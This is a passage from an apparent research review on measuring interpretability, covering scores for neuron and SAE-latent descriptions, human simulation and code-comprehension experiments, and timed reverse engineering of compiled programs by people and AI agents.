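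$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.875, although the description led to a prediction of 0 for one of the two tokens that activated the unit. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change the score, because it measures how well the predictions match the pattern of the activations rather than their exact values.

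OpenAI said in its announcement of this work (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when the researchers trained the model being explained with different activation functions. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and that the units had little causal influence on how the model handled the concepts named in the descriptions.

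Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation, so later researchers used yes-or-no questions instead, as in the detection test. In a variant called *fuzzing*, the language model receives a passage with some tokens marked and classifies whether they fit the description.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) showed that simple rules can score well on such tests without using the description. Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores of SAE latents, usually cuts its activating passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. On its fuzzing tests for 500 latents, answering yes whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979. Language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so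 Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. OpenAI's data for GPT-2 have a similar flaw, because they list the most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout the first five passages and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

Chen saw no sign that the language models had used the middle-token cue, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it. When Chen cut passages at random places, which removes the cue, one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations. Shuffling the descriptions between latents lowered the correlation to 0.013. Descriptions can therefore carry information about the latents, but a high score is weak evidence that they do unless it is higher than the scores of rules that ignore the descriptions.

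The odd-one-out test doesn't use descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose show people four passages that activate a latent and ask them to pick out a fifth that doesn't. The four come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating tokens in these passages and random tokens in the fifth, so that the highlighting alone doesn't give it away. People averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

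Paulo and Belrose also compared people's scores on 56 latents with two kinds of score based on written descriptions, fuzzing (a correlation of 0.69) and detection (0.50). People's scores correlated more strongly (0.84) with those of a language model doing the odd-one-out test itself. Two participants agreed closely on 40 latents (a correlation of 0.87), but the participants were the researchers themselves. They already knew how SAE latents behave, and newcomers might find different latents easy.

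### Running a model by hand

In the second kind of experiment, participants receive the whole model and calculate its output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with three models:

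- a decision tree, drawn as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions
- a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability
- a very small neural network

For the last two, participants filled in the arithmetic on a worksheet that explained every step. The data were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject.

After calculating one output, participants had to say what the model would output if one of the inputs changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for new ones. Participants who guessed would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

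| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the neural network, answers about the changed input were not reliably better than guessing.

Slack and colleagues asked whether the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input could predict these results. In a decision tree, each question the input passes through takes three operations, and the end takes two more. In their example, an input that passes through five questions therefore takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32.

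People took longer as the number of operations increased, and some needed more than 30 minutes for the neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. The operation counts for logistic regressions and neural networks didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of model type. Slack and colleagues call the result for time "perhaps not surprising", since the worksheets led people through each operation.

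Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote *decision sets* (lists of if-then rules) about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or say whether a changed input would alter the answer. Of 900 people recruited, 367 met the conditions for the analysis, mainly by getting a set of practice questions right, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

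Each extra line in the decision set added about 1 second to the average response time, each extra term in the rules' outputs added about 2 seconds, and each newly defined concept added about 6. Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no clear effect. A metric that counts only the length of an account would miss the number of new concepts, which affected response time most in these experiments.

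People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules contained a concept's full definition than when they referred to it by a name defined on a separate line. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The result fits poorly with using description length to measure how easy a model is to study, because naming a recurring pattern is one of the main ways to shorten a description. But each participant used a given set of names only once, whereas someone who studies a network for a week can learn a name on the first day and save time whenever it comes up again.

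None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules led to slower answers instead of wrong ones. If they are right, an experiment that measures accuracy alone can miss real differences in difficulty. People's ratings of how hard the rules were to use generally followed the response times, though paid participants may simply dislike questions that take longer.

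### When visible workings don't help

Making a model easier to simulate may not help people with the task they want it for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. All four versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

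Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Errors were smallest among those who could see the workings of the two-feature model and largest among those who could see the workings of the eight-feature model, so visible workings helped with the simple model but not with the complicated one.

When people estimated the prices of ordinary apartments, they followed the predictions of the simple, visible model no more closely than those of an eight-feature model with hidden workings, although following the simple model would have made their estimates more accurate. The first two experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom in the first experiment and $35,000 in the second, for which the researchers divided the prices by ten. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake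 less than people who couldn't.

The likely reason is too much information. In the fourth experiment, pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost removed the difference. In the third, people first gave their own estimates without seeing the model, and those who could then see its workings corrected the mistake better than before. The participants were members of the public, and a researcher looking for errors in a network would probably check more carefully. Still, the experiments show that a person can predict a model's ordinary outputs well and miss the case where it goes wrong, so a test of understanding should use the task that matters.

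### Automatic metrics that don't match people

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, directly compared human performance with a metric computed without people. They used three methods that score each pixel of a photograph by its importance to a network's prediction. For each photograph of a happy or angry face, they started with the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and gradually revealed more, up to 60%. They asked 62 people to name the emotion at each stage. For the automatic metric, they gave the same partial images to the network and measured how well it predicted the emotion.

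People did best with guided backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. This order held for most amounts of visible image. The network's results had no stable order, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the two kinds of metric are not correlated, but they don't report a correlation coefficient, and a ranking of three methods would give little support for one. All three methods explained the same network, so the study compares explanation methods and doesn't show which networks are easier to study.

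*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reaches a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which tell someone how an input would have to change to get a different output. It compares seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of the explanations. In one dataset, several metrics, including sparsity and diversity, correlated negatively with satisfaction. In another, diversity and two other metrics correlated positively with several ratings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. A third dataset showed no consistent relationship. The ratings are opinions and may not match how well people could use the explanations.

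The MIS probably does so much better because it copies the participants' task, comparing the same images with a model trained on human judgments of similarity. Biessmann and Refiano's automatic metric depends on what a network can recognise in a partly hidden face, and the network may use pixels that mean nothing to a person. In Paulo and Belrose's results, too, the automatic score that agreed best with people came from a language model taking the same test. An automatic score that replaces human participants needs to be based on the task they would do, and nobody has yet based one on working out an unknown mechanism.

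### Recognising and executing are different from discovering

In the two-image task, the researcher has already chosen the unit and collected its clearest examples, but someone reverse-engineering a network has to find out which units matter and how they work together. A unit's score contains no information about this, because it depends only on which inputs activate the unit. If we replaced every later layer so that the network did a different job, the score would stay the same.

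Clear units should still save some time, because a researcher has to interpret the parts of a circuit before explaining how they interact. The saving depends on how much of the work is identifying units. If a researcher spends one hour identifying units and nine hours testing how they interact, halving the identification time saves only half an hour out of ten.

Hand simulation has the opposite problem. Participants see the entire mechanism, but the instructions tell them what to do at each step, so they have nothing to discover. More steps take more time almost by definition, even in a list of meaningless sums. The relationship between operations and time is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger model is harder to understand.

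How hard a calculation is to carry out can differ greatly from how hard it is to understand, as two small examples show. Adding the first 100 odd numbers by hand takes 99 additions, but someone who notices that the running totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16 can guess that the answer is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ without doing the remaining additions. The second calculation subtracts 1 from a positive whole number $n$ and keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both $n$ and $n - 1$. This takes two operations, and a person who knows binary can do it in seconds, but they might do it many times without realising that the result is zero exactly when $n$ is a power of two. Measured by the number of operations, the first calculation is far harder than the second.

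Slack and colleagues' second question offers some evidence that the gap is real. Of the people who got the neural network's first output right, 61% were also right after the small change, compared with 83% for the decision tree. Some correct first answers were lucky guesses, which lowers both figures, probably the network's more. Even so, many people who had just worked through every calculation in the network could not say how it would respond to a slightly different input.

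The tasks also differ greatly in length. Participants in these experiments spent seconds on a unit or a set of rules, and at most a little over half an hour on a network with a handful of units. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of three circuits they had chosen for their simplicity. A metric could predict performance on the short tasks but fail on the long one, where researchers may spend most of their time forming wrong hypotheses and finding out why they are wrong. Experiments with programmers are closer to that kind of work, because participants often have to figure out what unfamiliar code does before they can answer questions about it.

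## Program comprehension experiments: do code metrics predict how long developers take?

Software engineers have long wanted a metric, computed from a program's text, that predicts how hard the program will be to understand. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that developers spend 58 to 70% of their time understanding code. The proposed metrics resemble the label-free metrics for neural networks, and researchers have tested many of them on people reading real code.

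### What the metrics count

The simplest metric is the number of lines, usually excluding blank lines and comments. *Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a program. If we draw the program as a graph, with blocks of instructions as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges, the complexity is $E - N + 2$ for $E$ edges and $N$ nodes. For a single method (a named piece of code that does one job), this is usually the number of decisions plus one.

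*Halstead volume* treats a program as a string of symbols. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, give the formula, which for $n$ symbols in total and $\eta$ different ones is

$$V = n \log_2 \eta.$$

The line y = x + 5 has five symbols, all different, so its volume is about 11.6 bits. Volume is a description length that leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, much like the formula for sparse autoencoders. The line total = price + 5 has the same volume, although a reader learns much more from it.

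The company SonarSource introduced *Cognitive Complexity* in 2017 as a metric meant to measure understandability directly. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) explain in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* that it adds 1 for each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, and more if the break is nested inside another. Two loops in a row score 2 and a loop inside a loop scores 3, whereas cyclomatic complexity is 3 for both.

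Two other metrics apply to larger systems. *Coupling* is how much modules depend on each other, and *cohesion* is how closely the contents of one module are related.

| Code metric | Closest counterpart in a neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | Number of units or nonzero weights |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Weight sparsity, since both depend on the number of connections and not on their arrangement |
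| Halstead volume | Description length |
| Coupling and cohesion | Modularity |
| Cognitive Complexity | No close counterpart |

### 121 metrics and 50 methods

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics together in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. Most describe the code, but some describe its documentation or the reader's experience. The researchers chose 50 Java methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten real systems so that the methods' metrics differed as much as possible. The 63 participants, 13 professional developers and 50 students, each read up to eight methods. They could open related code and search the web. When they thought they understood a method, they pressed a button that hid it, then answered three questions about it.

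The researchers compared metrics and outcomes with Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 73 metrics left after they removed near-duplicates, only one, which measures how regularly conditions are spread over the lines, had a correlation above 0.1 with reading time (0.11). The strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.16 and, contrary to expectation, meant that developers gave fewer correct answers about methods with a more coherent vocabulary. An earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations instead of 444, had found ten metrics that correlated weakly with time.

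Reading time in this experiment is the time participants took to believe they understood a method, and those who gave up have no reading time. In about 20% of evaluations, people said they understood the method and then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. A hard method can therefore have a short average reading time if the people who struggled with it gave up or wrongly believed they understood it.

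Combining metrics helped somewhat. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct answers but only 0.18 with time. The time predictions were typically off by about two minutes, when the average reading took 143 seconds. In 2018, Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the smaller data set, using a method that picks out a few useful metrics from many, to predict whether a reader would get at least two answers right. Given one random case where the reader did and one where the reader didn't, their model ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scalabrino and colleagues later reached 72% with more data. Some of the later models' predictive power comes from information about the reader, since the models for five of the six prediction targets used the reader's years of Java experience.

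### A metric that does correlate with time

Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected data from ten earlier experiments, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues, and computed the Cognitive Complexity of all 427 pieces of code. In the nine experiments that measured time, the average correlation between Cognitive Complexity and time was 0.54, although individual experiments ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. The average correlation with correctness was only −0.13. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it. Lage and colleagues explained their results with decision sets in the same way.

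A correlation of 0.54 for Cognitive Complexity looks incompatible with the failure of nearly all of the 121 metrics. Cognitive Complexity was not one of them, but cyclomatic complexity and nesting were, and combining those two in a new way seems unlikely to make so much difference.

Much of the gap arises because Scalabrino and colleagues correlated metrics with single evaluations, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each piece of code. We can roughly estimate the effect from the published figures for correct answers. In Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct answers has a variance of about 0.14 over all evaluations, and the variance among readers of the same method averages 0.13. Differences between methods therefore account for about 7% of the variance (4 to 11%, allowing for rounding). Even a perfect measure of a method's difficulty could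 correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$ with a single reader's score. Averaging the scores of nine readers per method would raise this limit to about 0.64.

The two studies also report correlations on different scales. Muñoz Barón and colleagues converted Kendall correlations to the Pearson scale, where the numbers are larger. If the data are normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.36.

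The choice of code probably matters too, though not because Cognitive Complexity varied too little to predict much. Scalabrino and colleagues' methods had the widest range of the ten experiments, from 0 to 46, while the maximum in the other nine was 16. Their methods did vary less in length than real code does, because the researchers deliberately left out methods that seemed trivial or too complex.

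The participants' tasks also differed. In four of the nine experiments that measured time, people had to calculate a program's output. These four supplied 201 of the 327 pieces of code. Code with more loops usually takes more steps to execute, so some of the correlation may reflect the number of steps people had to work through, as in Slack and colleagues' experiment, where people took longer to run larger models by hand.

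### The same code with different readers

Kapitsaki and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a 2023 experiment that had found a link between code metrics and how long developers take to fix bugs. In the original experiment, three Master's students in Italy fixed bugs in 28 methods from two Java libraries. The researchers measured the time until each corrected method passed its tests, so students couldn't do well just by believing they understood the code. Models based on code metrics predicted these times with a typical error of 27 to 32%.

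In the replication, seven Bachelor's students in Cyprus worked on the same methods. This time the researchers found no correlation between any metric and how long the students took. Their two best models had errors of 42% and 48%, even though the models covered only completed tasks. On eight methods, one student succeeded and at least one other failed. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest took 1.7 to 2.9 times as long as the fastest.

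Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that readers' skill matters much more than the code, and that metrics can predict time only among readers of similar ability. They found similarly large differences between readers in Scalabrino and colleagues' data. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and the groups had only three and seven students.

The original link may also have been weaker than it sounds. Kapitsaki and colleagues list times for the 28 methods, with an average of 28.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 11.8. These times probably come from the original experiment. If so, always guessing the average would have given an error of about a third, and the models would have done only slightly better.

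If one person studies the first program and another studies the second, the difference in their times is weak evidence about the programs, because the readers also differ. Metrics can still be useful, because a researcher can give each reader several pieces of code and compare only that reader's own times.

### Longer code takes longer to read

A metric can also predict time without measuring anything new. Suppose people take exactly two seconds per line, whatever the code contains, and read two snippets of each length:

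| Lines | Decisions in one snippet | Decisions in the other | Reading time for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 20 s |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 40 s |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 60 s |

The number of decisions in a code snippet has a correlation of 0.85 with the time developers take, but only because longer snippets tend to contain more decisions. Among snippets of the same length, the number of decisions makes no difference to that time.

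With real data, a *partial correlation* estimates what a metric $M$ adds to length $L$ in predicting time $T$:

$$r_{MT \cdot L} = \frac{r_{MT} - r_{ML}\,r_{LT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ML}^2)(1 - r_{LT}^2)}}.$$

If a metric correlates at 0.9 with code length, and length correlates at 0.6 with time, the metric will correlate at 0.54 with time even if it adds no information beyond length. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found the same average correlation with time for Cognitive Complexity. The match isn't evidence that length explains their result, but length remains a possible explanation because they report no analysis that holds it constant.

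There is a similar result for formal verifiers, programs that try to prove that code is free of certain errors. An earlier analysis had found that verifiers give more false warnings on code that people find harder to understand, with a correlation of 0.23. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, added the number of warnings to models that already used other code metrics and the reader's experience. Predictions did not improve significantly, apparently because the warnings added little information beyond the simpler metrics.

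Holding length constant can also hide a real benefit. Splitting a tangled method into three clear ones usually adds a few lines, so someone who compares only programs of equal length would never compare the two versions. Still, a metric for neural networks is worth computing only if it outperforms a simple count of units or connections.

### Modular structure

Experiments on single methods can hardly test modularity, because a reader given one method doesn't have to decide which parts of the program to ignore. Scalabrino and colleagues left out metrics that apply only to whole systems, and Arvan and colleagues used only methods with no dependencies beyond Java's standard library.

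Scalabrino and colleagues describe two earlier studies of larger programs. In one, six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks, and they needed less effort on code that was better structured, better organised and more self-descriptive. This fits the case for modularity, but good structure may simply go together with good names and careful programmers. The other study, by Bansiya and Davis, tested a formula whose score rises with cohesion and falls with coupling. Its scores for 14 versions of a program correlated with the overall judgments of 11 of the 13 evaluators. The evaluators gave opinions about quality, and nobody timed how long they took to understand the program. However, De Silva and colleagues list coupling and cohesion among the traditional metrics that correlate poorly with measures of human comprehension.

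Scalabrino and colleagues' interviews also hint that strong coupling between classes makes code harder to understand. When five experienced developers read the method that earlier participants had found hardest, four failed to understand it in the time they were willing to spend. Two blamed its dependence on other classes that were themselves hard to understand. A better test would divide the same program into modules in different ways and time people as they answer the same questions about each version.

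### Choosing what to time

All these experiments depend on how researchers measure understanding. Arvan and colleagues compared 14 common measures with the judgment of five experienced software engineers. The engineers ranked eight Java methods by difficulty, read each other's anonymous reasons, and revised their rankings over three rounds. Their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods were all 18 to 22 lines long, so the engineers saw clear differences in difficulty that had little to do with length.

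Then 44 students worked on the same methods. Their tasks included predicting the output for a given input, describing what the method does, and answering a question about its syntax, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition. The time students took to predict outputs matched the experts' ranking best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.71 for the time to write a description and 0.50 for students' own ratings of how hard each method was. Syntax questions had the lowest correlations, −0.21 for time and −0.37 for correctness.

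Eight methods form only 28 pairs, so the top measures are hard to separate. A correlation of 0.86 means that the two rankings order about 26 pairs the same way, and the next best measure, the time taken to give a correct output, matches on about one pair fewer. The gap between these measures and syntax questions is much larger. This gap matters for neural networks because a question such as "which units feed into this attention head?" is a syntax question, which a reader can answer quickly from a diagram without knowing what the head does. Questions about what the model will do on a new input are probably a better standard.

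The students also got faster with practice, spending about 16 seconds less on each successive method with no significant loss of accuracy. Anyone who times readers on several programs or networks therefore has to vary the order in which readers see them.

Some researchers measure mental effort instead. In *NRevisit*, Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 35 programmers and counted how often they returned to each region of the code. The counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort estimated from brain activity, though the experiment used only four programs. Such counts could help show where a reader gets stuck, but they can't predict how hard a program will be before someone reads it.

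### Predicting which of two programs is easier

Predicting which of two programs is easier may be enough if difficulty is hard to predict on an absolute scale. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, tested this on 150 pieces of Java code with about 12,500 human evaluations. They trained models to predict seven measures, which included correct answers and readability ratings but not time.

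Models that predicted a score for each piece of code often did worse than simple guessing strategies, such as always giving the most common answer, and beat them by at most 33.4%. Models that compared two pieces of code beat these strategies in 96.8% of the configurations tested, by up to 159.8%. Predictions for individual developers were less consistent.

The percentages exaggerate the difference. For one absolute measure, guessing scored 0.63 out of 1, so a perfect model could improve on it by only 59%. The largest relative improvement was over a guessing score of 0.36, which a perfect model could improve by 179%. The absolute models also had to predict averages rounded to whole categories, which discards some information that the relative models could use.

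Some of the relative scores also look too good. By the estimate above, differences between methods explain about 7% of the variance in correct answers. With nine readers per method, someone who knew every method's true difficulty would correctly predict which of two methods had the higher measured average only about 72% of the time, or 76% at the upper end of the estimate. The best model scored 0.89 on a measure that is close to the share of correct predictions. De Silva and colleagues tested the models only on methods outside the training data, so there is no obvious mistake, but it is hard to see how a model could predict the noise in readers' answers. Another group should repeat the result on new data.

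The basic idea is still appealing for neural networks because someone choosing between two ways of training a model only needs the metric to rank them correctly. The metric doesn't have to predict that one model will take 14 hours to understand and the other 20.

### When readers can see the score

A metric can influence the judgments that researchers use to test it. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed students three Java methods together with a made-up understandability score. One group saw a score of 4 out of 10 for every method, and the other saw 8, which supposedly meant harder code. Both groups saw the same methods, and neither the students nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

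The 43 students in the analysis worked out what each method returned for five inputs and then rated its difficulty from 0 to 10. Ratings for the three methods added up to an average of 15.4 among students shown the lower score, compared with 20.8 in the other group. The fake scores differed by 12 points in total and shifted the ratings by almost half that amount. A combined measure of speed and correctness averaged 0.37 in both groups, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

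Researchers who study neural networks usually know which model they trained to be sparse or modular, so their expectations may bias their judgment of how easy its circuits are to understand. Timed questions with known answers reduce this risk, as does testing readers who don't know how the network was trained.

### From source code to neural networks

Source code has names and comments written for other people to read. All five developers whom Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed mentioned the quality of names, and four mentioned comments. A reader who sees the method name isValidProjectName, from Arvan and colleagues' study, can guess most of what the method does before reading its first line. Structural metrics don't capture this information, which may be one reason they predict so little. A neural network has no such names or comments, so its structure could matter more to someone studying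 it.

Programmers also tend to rewrite code that their colleagues can't follow, so the most tangled structures may be rare in established projects. Ordinary training doesn't favor networks that people can follow. Networks may therefore vary much more in how tangled they are than the methods in these experiments did, which would make a useful metric easier to detect.

Differences between readers probably also matter when people study networks. One of the 50 Java methods that Scalabrino and colleagues used deals with a dialect of the database language SQL, and its results varied the most. Three of the five developers said that a reader needs to know about SQL dialects to understand it. Similarly, someone who has seen many attention heads that copy earlier words will recognise another one quickly. Giving each reader several networks would reduce this problem but create another, because what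 they learn from the first network may help them with the second, which is less of a problem with unrelated Java methods.

The experiments with code also leave out the work of finding a network's parts and deciding which small effects to ignore. A programmer starts with variables and functions that someone has already separated and named. Olah compares neural networks to compiled programs, and studying a compiled program is closer to studying a network than reading source code is.

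## Timed reverse engineering of unfamiliar programs by people and AI agents

When a compiler turns source code into a runnable program, it discards the comments and usually most of the names. Security analysts routinely work out what such programs do. Tools such as IDA Pro help them by *decompiling* a program, or producing approximate source code with placeholder names. Olah's comparison of neural networks to compiled programs has limits, because a compiled program still consists of separate functions that a person designed. But reverse engineering research has records of how long readers took and how much they understood, which research on neural networks mostly lacks.

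### Points of understanding per minute

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 self-described experts and 24 novices to study two small programs, a server with its own communication protocol (RPC) and an encrypted file manager (Secrets). Participants could read the programs in IDA Pro but not run them. They stopped when they felt they understood a program, and described in writing how it worked. For one program, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model for help.

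The researchers graded each description from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific facts, such as which standard algorithms the program uses, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. Two graders working independently agreed on 753 of 768 points. The *understanding rate* is then

$$U = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{minutes taken}}.$$

Experts averaged 0.08 points per minute (equivalent to 6 points in 75 minutes) and novices 0.06, a statistically significant difference. These rates probably include sessions with AI help, although Basque and colleagues describe them as unaided, because the average scores reported with them (4.79 and 3.12) match the averages over all sessions. Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.04.

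Experts and novices differed almost entirely in the points they scored, since experts spent an average of 67 minutes on a program and novices 70. Participants chose when to stop, as in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment with Java methods.

The rate can also reward stopping early. Suppose one reader earns two easy points in 10 minutes and gives up, while another earns all eight in an hour. The first reader understood less but has the higher rate, 0.20 points per minute against 0.13. This rubric does include easy points, such as one for writing that Secrets manages files. Time-to-understanding avoids the problem because it sets the standard in advance. For example, it could measure how long each reader takes to earn six points.

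The researchers used code metrics to choose two programs meant to be equally difficult, so the study is also a small test of those metrics. Both programs have 26 functions. RPC has 427 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 29, and Secrets has 461 lines and a complexity of 31. People spent almost the same time on each (68 and 70 minutes), and their unaided understanding rates didn't differ significantly. But over all sessions they averaged 4.6 points on RPC and 3.3 on Secrets. A point may not mean the same thing on two different rubrics, so this doesn't prove that Secrets was harder, but it leaves some doubt about whether programs with similar metrics were equally difficult.

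### The same programs with AI readers

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave both programs to nine language models. Each model worked as an agent that could query IDA Pro but, like the human participants, could not run the program. Each model analyzed each program five times. Another language model graded the reports on the seven specific points and agreed with human annotators in 94.5% of 200 cases. For comparison, the researchers ranked the 48 people by understanding rate on each program.

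| Reader | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

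GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top ten people on both programs, in that the data rule out a deficit of more than one point. The models were also 7.2 times as fast on RPC, averaging 10.5 minutes against 75.0, and 4.2 times as fast on Secrets, averaging 11.1 minutes against 46.6. Some of this speed advantage could come from memory, because the programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training.

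All three groups of people scored about a point higher on RPC, while the three weakest models scored about two points higher on Secrets. Part of this reversal reflects how little the models read. Of the 17 runs that scored zero, 12 ended after at most two meaningful requests for information, and a model that has read almost nothing can still guess from the name that Secrets encrypts files. Two programs are also too few to establish a pattern. Still, a single difficulty score for each program could not have ranked them correctly for both the people and the weakest models.

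The successful models also read the programs differently from people. People mostly followed the program's structure, moving from a function to one that it calls or that calls it. On RPC, 7% of a typical top participant's moves were jumps between functions at different levels with no direct call between them, compared with 82% for the three best models. Repeats made up 86% of people's function views, compared with 8% for the models, though both groups viewed over 90% of the functions. People renamed and annotated parts as they went, but the best models never did, presumably because everything they had read was still in their context window (the text a model can take into account at once).

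These habits suggest that structure may matter less to a model that reads each function once. In the earlier study, Basque and colleagues found that people returned more often to longer functions, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. Such a model doesn't do this rereading. Simon's argument for modularity also assumes a reader who can keep only part of a system in mind, so it may be weaker when the whole system fits into the reader's memory.

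### Better information and weaker readers

Doria and colleagues then put the complete decompiled code into the prompt, so the models no longer had to request it piece by piece. The six open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained an average of 2.7 points on RPC and 1.4 on Secrets. Gemma 4 31B went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC, about as good as the top ten people. The three commercial models showed no significant change. Giving the nine models a plain listing of machine instructions, which is harder to read than decompiled code, did not reliably improve their scores as a group.

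In these results, a change can be large without being statistically significant. In another test, the models still requested functions one at a time but received the original source code, with its real names. The commercial models gained 1.07 points on RPC, more than the 0.67 gained by the open-weight ones, but their results varied too much for the gain to be statistically significant. The evidence for a small effect is clearer for the three best models, whose average scores changed by less than 0.3 points on either program, though they had little room to improve on RPC because they were already close to full marks.

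With source code, however, the same three models looked at 65% of RPC's functions instead of 89%, and at 33% of Secrets' functions instead of 73%. This effect of clear names does not show up in their scores.

Help from a language model also affected people unevenly. It raised the novices' understanding rate from 0.04 to 0.07, about the experts' level, but didn't significantly change the experts' rate. Basque and colleagues found that experts with AI help spent much less time on four functions that implement well-known algorithms, but more time on two custom ones.

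### Code metrics and language-model errors

Researchers designed most code metrics for human readers, so the metrics may not work for AI. Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They showed models a Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was correct. Using about 300 metrics, including length, cyclomatic complexity and counts of individual instructions, they then tried to predict which questions each model would get right.

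The researchers report the *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. After the researchers narrowed the metrics to the most useful ones, the average AUROC was 0.63. The strongest signals mostly reflected code length. A small language model trained to predict success directly from the code, input and output reached 0.86.

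Mächtle and colleagues conclude that models understand code in ways that differ from human reasoning. The figure of 0.63 is weak support for this, because predictors based mainly on code metrics scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on the same measure for people reading Java methods. These scores give no evidence that the metrics work worse for AI readers than for people.

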